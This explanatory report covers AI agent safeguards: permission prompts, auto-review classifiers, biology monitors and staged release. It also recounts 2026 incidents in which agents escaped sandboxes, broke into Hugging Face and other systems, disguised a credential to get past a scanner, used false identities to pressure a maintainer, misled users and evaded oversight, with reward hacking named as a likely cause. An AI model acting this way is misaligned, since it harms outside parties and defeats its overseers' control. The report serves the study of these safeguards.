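Recall doesn't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its users would soon stop reading.

It also doesn't measure what happens after the agent asks. A user may approve without looking, or may not answer at all. The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue automatically when it asked for feedback and got none. Continuing without an answer is reasonable for a question about slide layout, but it would make a request for confirmation worthless.

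If an attacker has deceived the agent, its question to the user may be misleading. In the earlier example, an agent fooled by the false message about Bob's address might ask, "Shall I send Bob the client notes?" The user would say yes, and the attacker would receive the notes. ChatGPT agent let users review the current state of the task before they answered, so a careful user might have noticed the strange address. A safer prompt would prominently display the recipient's address, taken directly from the email the agent is about to send, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

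Even an accurate prompt can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises products that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, because the user can only guess.

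A harmless-looking action may complete a harmful series. For example, an agent might copy private notes into a folder and later ask to share the folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the current action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequences.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts tend to approve them out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, which in manual mode asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

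Most commands are safe and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

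The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Neither point easily explains the decline over a session. Fatigue might explain it, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could produce the same pattern. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to replace manual review.

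In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the agent asked some participants about each action as it came up, and they approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond their request. That is still a lot, but far below the 86% of Anthropic's testers who let the dangerous command through. The rate evidently depends on the task and the prompts.

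Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

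Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, the outlines of a whole task that the agent can present before starting work, but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejected plans must reflect disagreements about how to do the work rather than safety concerns. Still, people seem to read proposals that are rare and that they can understand. In this respect, ChatGPT agent's confirmations for things like purchases and emails were closer to plans than to shell commands, so the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment may be too pessimistic for them.

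### Letting a second model approve

Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model answers most of the permission prompts. Anthropic's version, auto mode, has been the default on every Claude Code plan since release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The Codex equivalent is Auto-review, which checks commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no approval. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of the seven and stops to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

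Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit project files without review. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first quickly blocks anything doubtful, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. A compromised agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and text planted on a page doesn't reach the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

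The second stage reduces interruptions but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Anthropic exempts these edits because the user can review them later, but a review helps only if it happens before the change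 takes effect.

The table compares the published miss rates.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 128 ambiguous scenarios, tested independently | 81% |
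| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

Only the first two rows compare reviewers on the same actions. In those rows, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The other rows mainly show how much the result depends on the difficulty of the test. Auto-review denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved, which is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate for it. Some of those denials may have been correct, since users approve things they shouldn't.

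A reviewer also adds less when the agent is already hard to fool. In the evaluation Anthropic commissioned, every injection failed with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the result is mostly evidence about the models. Review helped GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex more, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. Tenten reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's tests of unintended behaviour during computer use, where Auto-review cut the rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer Astra.

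Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also don't consider it a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### Who should decide

Critics can fairly object that a confirmation moves responsibility from the developer to the user. OpenAI told customers that "you're always in control" and that they should weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent. If something goes wrong, the developer can point out that the user clicked "yes". That is unfair when the user had no realistic way to judge the request, for example because the prompt didn't show the contents of a script.

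The best reply is that only the user knows what they wanted. The errors of Anthropic's classifier support this. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every attempted fix did more harm than good.

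Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. When a user denies an agent's request, the agent usually looks for another way to reach the same goal. This helps only if the user objected to the method rather than the goal.

Asking users to set rules in advance doesn't solve the problem. In an early sample of 94 people from the experiment on user-written policies, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered prompts as they arose. Judging a particular email on the screen is easier than foreseeing every action an agent might take.

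The case for asking the user is stronger for purchases, messages and deletions than for technical commands. A developer can test whether a script is dangerous better than most users can, and should remain responsible for that even if the user clicks "approve". The user can better judge whether to send a particular message to a particular person, provided the prompt shows the real recipient and content. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A reviewer with the right expertise may catch what the classifier misses.

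## Safeguards for release to many users

Confirmations and sandboxes protect one session at a time. A developer that releases an agent to millions of people also has to plan for failures too rare to show up in testing.

Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work had more than 35 million weekly users by September 2026. If each user ran one task a week, a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would happen about 35 times a week. A tester would have to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once.

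More users also means more people with bad intentions. If one user in 100,000 wanted help with a serious crime, there would be 350 of them among 35 million. Once a skilled person finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, anyone can copy it. A wide release also brings in careless users, who may leave every connector on or paste a password into the chat, and a popular agent is a more attractive target for attackers.

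### Staged rollout and message caps

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists staged deployment as one way to control access to a model. A developer that releases a model to a small group first can find common faults while few people are exposed to them.

OpenAI moved quickly through the stages of ChatGPT agent's release. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* reported that Plus and Team subscribers waited about a week longer than Pro subscribers because demand was higher than OpenAI had expected. Business and education customers got access on 8 August 2025, three weeks after the launch, according to OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI did not explain the longer wait in Europe in its launch post.

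OpenAI explained only one delay, which was about capacity, and did not say that any stage depended on safety results from the one before. A week with a small group is long enough to discover that an agent often buys the wrong product, but probably too short to discover thefts, which victims may not notice for months.

OpenAI also capped use at 400 messages a month for Pro subscribers and 40 for other paying users, who could buy more with credits. With 40 messages, someone looking for weaknesses in the safeguards has to choose each attempt carefully. But a single message can start a long task with many actions, and a determined user can buy credits or open more accounts. OpenAI listed the caps under availability rather than safety, so it probably set them mainly to manage computing costs.

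### Blocked sites, bans and repairs

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities. The block works even when a user disguises the purpose of a request well enough to fool the model. However, the agent could still reach similar sites that OpenAI hasn't added to the blocklist.

OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban users who break its rules. For biological threats, it tries to recognise banned people who return under another account, and it may notify the police in extreme cases. Bans are useful because a monitor that misses one of a user's harmful requests may catch the next, and the user then loses all access.

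OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its red teamers. The process sent every active tester to the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. This was an easy test because the testers spent their time trying to obtain dangerous material. A real offender might ask a few dangerous questions among weeks of ordinary work.

OpenAI also started a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report weaknesses, to find universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it should refuse, and a universal one works on many different requests. The researchers OpenAI selected had to get through a series of steps using a single jailbreak strategy.

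A repair team handles these reports, along with jailbreaks that OpenAI finds on social media or in its own traffic. The team reproduces the attack, confirms that the automated systems missed it, and patches those systems. It may also decide that the model needs retraining.

Having many users helps a developer find and block new attacks. Willison noted that OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new patterns of prompt injection, so a successful attack should not work for long. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes a similar aim of finding attacks earlier and fixing them faster. The first victims still lose their data, but rapid repair limits the harm from a theft that an attacker would repeat thousands of times. It is a poor safeguard against a biological attack, because the first success could be a catastrophe.

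### Why OpenAI treated the launch as High capability

OpenAI built its most elaborate safeguards for ChatGPT agent around biological risk. A model reaches the company's threshold for High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but its recent models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model up to it. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT agent was the first model the company classified as High for biological risk.

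SecureBio had found the agent better than o3 at questions that required a thorough literature search, but *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, concluded that it performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. In one of these tests, which involved finding the mistakes in 108 laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than the other models but below the median expert, who scored 42%.

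The precaution was reasonable because OpenAI risked helping someone start an epidemic if it was not cautious enough, which would be far worse than blocking some biologists' harmless questions.

OpenAI worked with outside experts to map how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, including which steps the attacker could not skip and where AI would help most. The analysis covered both novices and experts. It suggested that an attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months, which would give OpenAI time to detect and ban the account.

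OpenAI then divided biological content into categories:

- Weaponization covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
- High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, growing or spreading a self-replicating agent, which may also be useful for making vaccines.
- Low-risk dual use covers general scientific explanations.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. On difficult prompts written by red teamers with relevant PhDs, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini. The monitors had to catch the rest, about one response in eight.

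### What the monitors catch

The first monitor is a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model categorizes it and determines whether the user may see it. The system covers all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

Recall is the share of content a monitor should flag that it does flag. Precision is the share of flagged content that the monitor should have flagged.

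| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | Resembled ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately difficult cases |

The system blocks dangerous content only if both monitors flag it. Out of 1,000 dangerous items, the classifier would flag 960 and send them to the reasoning monitor, which would catch about 804. The combined recall is about 80%, lower than either monitor's recall alone. The classifier would miss 40 items, which would never reach the reasoning monitor, and the reasoning monitor would miss another 156.

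The classifier's precision matters less because the reasoning monitor can still clear content flagged by mistake. About a quarter of what the classifier flags isn't about biology. In the reasoning monitor's test, about 35% of the content it flagged was permissible, and these false alarms block legitimate work. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous content.

The two tests used different material, so the 80% figure doesn't estimate how much dangerous content the system catches in real use. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, and on jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. Biology experts labelled each example by hand. Attackers will look for hard cases too, and easy examples might have produced a nearly perfect score without showing whether the monitor had improved on the cases it used to miss.

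The reasoning monitor's recall is therefore probably higher on straightforward dangerous requests. The classifier's 96% figure may be too high for attacks, since an attacker may disguise a biology question as something else. But the system checks each exchange at several points, so it may catch a problem in the answer that it missed in the question.

An attacker would also need many answers. If each dangerous answer had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance of ten in a row getting through would be about one in ten million. This calculation does not hold for a universal jailbreak, because a method that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the main focus of its work.

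### Outside tests of the biology safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks over four rounds. It first tested o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The institute could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker could not. OpenAI patched all seven attacks, but when it published the system card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system to test.

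FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, which got past some but not all layers of safeguards. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had similarly tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

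Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not report how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures is unclear.

Another study tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, helped people without a background in biology answer questions about making biological weapons. They took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the toxin abrin, they scored an average of 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

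These results make a large benefit to novices unlikely, at least within an hour. But OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the agent. OpenAI also cited the study as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous information over several sessions. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI expected a real attacker to persist for weeks or months.

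OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried to find them might be banned, and it expected to respond quickly to any that became public. The last reason is weaker if an attacker keeps the jailbreak secret.

### Access by trust level

Restrictions that hinder attackers also hinder vaccine researchers. In 2025, OpenAI was therefore building a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. These customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the agent would still not help with weaponization. OpenAI planned to consider each customer's security, biosafety controls and intended use before granting access.

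OpenAI later took a similar approach to cybersecurity, where finding a flaw in a program can help both defenders and attackers. In September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

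Vetting greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse these capabilities, but it makes each approved account more valuable to steal. OpenAI acknowledged that the safety of its biology programme would depend partly on the participants' security. Vetting covers the customer but not the web pages the agent reads, and an instruction planted in one of those pages could do more harm if it took control of an agent with fewer restrictions.

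### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Restricting access by trust level doesn't help if the model can't be trusted with any user's accounts. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more powerful successor to GPT-6 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. According to Business Standard, it also showed a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model* reported that the model could sometimes evade human oversight. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's safety bar.

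An honest, careful user would have little protection against such a model. The user might approve an action based on a false report of what the agent had already done. A staged rollout would affect fewer people, but each would face the same problem.

OpenAI says it manages risk mainly through sandboxing and monitoring while a model is in training. As the model gains broader access, its own behaviour and the controls around it become more important. OpenAI can confine a model that oversteps its authority to an isolated research environment, but a useful office agent needs access to email and files.

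OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. Its annual developer conference was the next day, it was competing with Anthropic and Meta, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its decision is therefore fairly good evidence that its safety tests can stop a release, though it doesn't show that they would catch every unsafe model.

### Dots

At the conference, OpenAI introduced Dots, its always-on agents, to paying customers. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, reassured users about this by describing the older model as much better aligned, meaning it behaves more as its developer intends.

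OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers in December 2026. The table compares ChatGPT agent at launch with that version of Dots, as described in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | Read-only connectors | More than 10,000 plug-ins and services, some of which let it order groceries or book tables |
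| Earlier conversations | Memory off | Uses context from ChatGPT and Codex |
| Passwords | User typed them into the browser | Can also use passwords saved in services such as 1Password |
| Purchases | Agent asked for confirmation | US Plus subscribers can authorise purchases through ChatGPT Wallet |
| Supervision | Watch Mode on sensitive sites | Activity view, where users can follow and stop tasks |

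OpenAI emphasised safeguards when it launched Dots. Business Standard reported that users can set rules for what their agents may do and when they must ask. Sensitive tasks, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data, require explicit consent. The article contains no warning like the one in the 2025 launch post.

By OpenAI's 2025 reasoning, Dots should have a higher inherent risk than ChatGPT agent because they can reach more services and work while nobody is watching. But GPT-6 Astra resists planted instructions much better than earlier models, so it is unclear whether the residual risk has gone up or down.

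OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses so they can read forwarded messages and manage schedules. If strangers can write to these addresses, attackers will have another direct way to plant instructions.

Dots rolled out more slowly than ChatGPT agent. Plus subscribers got access after about nine weeks, when OpenAI also expanded access in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also turned Dots on by default for Enterprise customers, so they may reach employees who never asked for an agent. Altman said people should expect a product for "billions of people someday."

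### Reassessment after release

Dots gave GPT-6 Astra new tools and new users weeks after OpenAI released the model. Such additions can make a safety assessment outdated even if the model doesn't change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, partly addresses this problem. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples include a serious incident, further training that changes the model's capabilities, and a change in the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk.

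The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety policy it maintains under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

The promise covers only severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but most thefts from users' mailboxes would still fall far below it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether an increase in risk is material, and the passage on updates sets no deadline for completing the new assessment.

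For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities suits agents poorly, because a new connector can make the same model much more dangerous. OpenAI's general promise to update the report would still apply if the connector materially increased the risk of severe harm. But the six-monthly check might not reveal the increase, so OpenAI would have to notice it some other way. The framework allows quicker evaluations when a model's "risk profile may have materially changed", but does not require them.

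## Agents that went beyond their permitted access in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 launch warning focused on prompt injection. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported agents that, with no attacker directing them, got around restrictions or attacked outside systems while trying to finish their assigned tasks.

An agent may understand its task well and still exceed its permitted access because a restriction blocks the result. This differs from ordinary mistakes, such as buying the wrong product, and can happen without the agent encountering a planted instruction. Any hard task with an obstacle gives the agent an occasion to overstep, and long tasks contain more obstacles.

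### Long tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods and made available for limited internal use. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, this model often kept trying, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its results on GitHub. Nobody had planted those instructions, but the failure resembles a prompt injection because the model put text it had read ahead of what its user wanted. OpenAI closed the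 submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge where a whole series of actions is leading.

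OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, when its models had been more likely to forget them, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity, although in one the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

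### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to attack computer systems.

The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left off the monitors it uses in products. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal server.

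The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, broke into its systems and took them from a live database. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had also communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the investigation, took no payment from OpenAI. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it didn't examine earlier incidents in training.

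Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and began containing it before the two companies made contact. OpenAI's team also noticed unusual activity, but the company could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. The agents had also reached accounts on other services, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

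Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that one compromised program should not be enough to give an agent internet access.

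### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. The models kept their safety training but ran without the monitors that Anthropic uses in its products.

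| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
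| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

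In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the prompt had given the models false information. Anthropic (2026) later revised this view after rerunning the models from various points in the recorded incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the targets were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue if it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had seemed the best behaved in the original incidents, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time partly by luck.

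Anthropic later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued a narrow goal. On this reading, correcting the false statement in the prompt is not enough, and developers also have to change how they train the models.

One likely cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed this. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. This is good evidence that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents, a link Anthropic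 calls a hypothesis. During a month-long review in the spring, the company had flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

Anthropic set rules for outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should keep tests offline by default, confirm that each task has a permitted solution, and run a monitor that can stop the test. In prompts, they should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first is still a clear instruction if someone has misconfigured the network.

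### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported every run of one test, including those in which nothing went wrong, so its results are closer to a measured rate. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

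| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

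Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for Sol. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and reused. Most of the actions also came from a single sustained effort. The 19 actions are therefore weaker evidence than 19 separate incidents would be.

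The test conditions also encouraged this behaviour. An error in some prompts led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents overstepped even with the correct instructions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding real-time test monitoring and narrower network controls. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that decision soon enough.

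### Ordinary websites

Anthropic widened its review beyond cybersecurity tests, and in October it reported milder cases from other kinds of work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. Another run involved a model sending the police a tip containing invented information, which the system flagged as spam. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a flaw to run its own commands on the server. Some of the cases involved US government websites.

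Southern (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the behaviour appeared in Anthropic's internal use as well as in tests. The company considered the real-world impact minimal, but it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also moved some public benchmarks offline or stopped running them. When it tested new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped every one, which is a modest result because the tools' developers already knew what the cases looked like.

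### Training without the live internet

The next incident occurred on 20 September, after OpenAI had removed live internet access from its frontier training. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration to get out of its closed environment and, Business Standard reported, reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused frontier training.

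It resumed on 1 October with stronger containment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where models can practise browsing and using applications without accessing real sites, so a mistake such as submitting the wrong form harms no one outside.

The closed environment still needs some connections, such as those for logging and authentication. OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave limited internet access. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The agents did find ways to escape from virtual machines and to exchange messages through shared hardware. OpenAI fixed many of the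 flaws and now uses this kind of testing in the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed.

OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not published criteria for deciding when they do. OpenAI's July account also helps explain a limitation of this approach, which is that tests never fully match real use. A model trained on stored pages will eventually work on live ones, where submitting a form has real consequences and a site may behave differently from its stored copy.

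### How OpenAI monitors its agents

By March 2026, OpenAI was using a model to review the work of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate testing, and none had triggered an alert at the highest level. But before July, OpenAI did not apply this monitoring to every training run and test in which models used tools.

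It has since extended the system. NDTV Profit describes four stages, arranged so that the most expensive checks are needed only for the most suspicious cases:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they pass to the next stage.
2. A second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised actions.
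3. An investigating agent reads the available record of the task and reconstructs what happened.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares that record with network logs and other outside evidence, and determines whether to alert a person.

If the classifiers wrongly pass the same misbehaviour 20 times, the random sample has about a 64% chance of including it at least once. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use skips the classifiers and goes straight to the second stage. Urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some pause the work automatically. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

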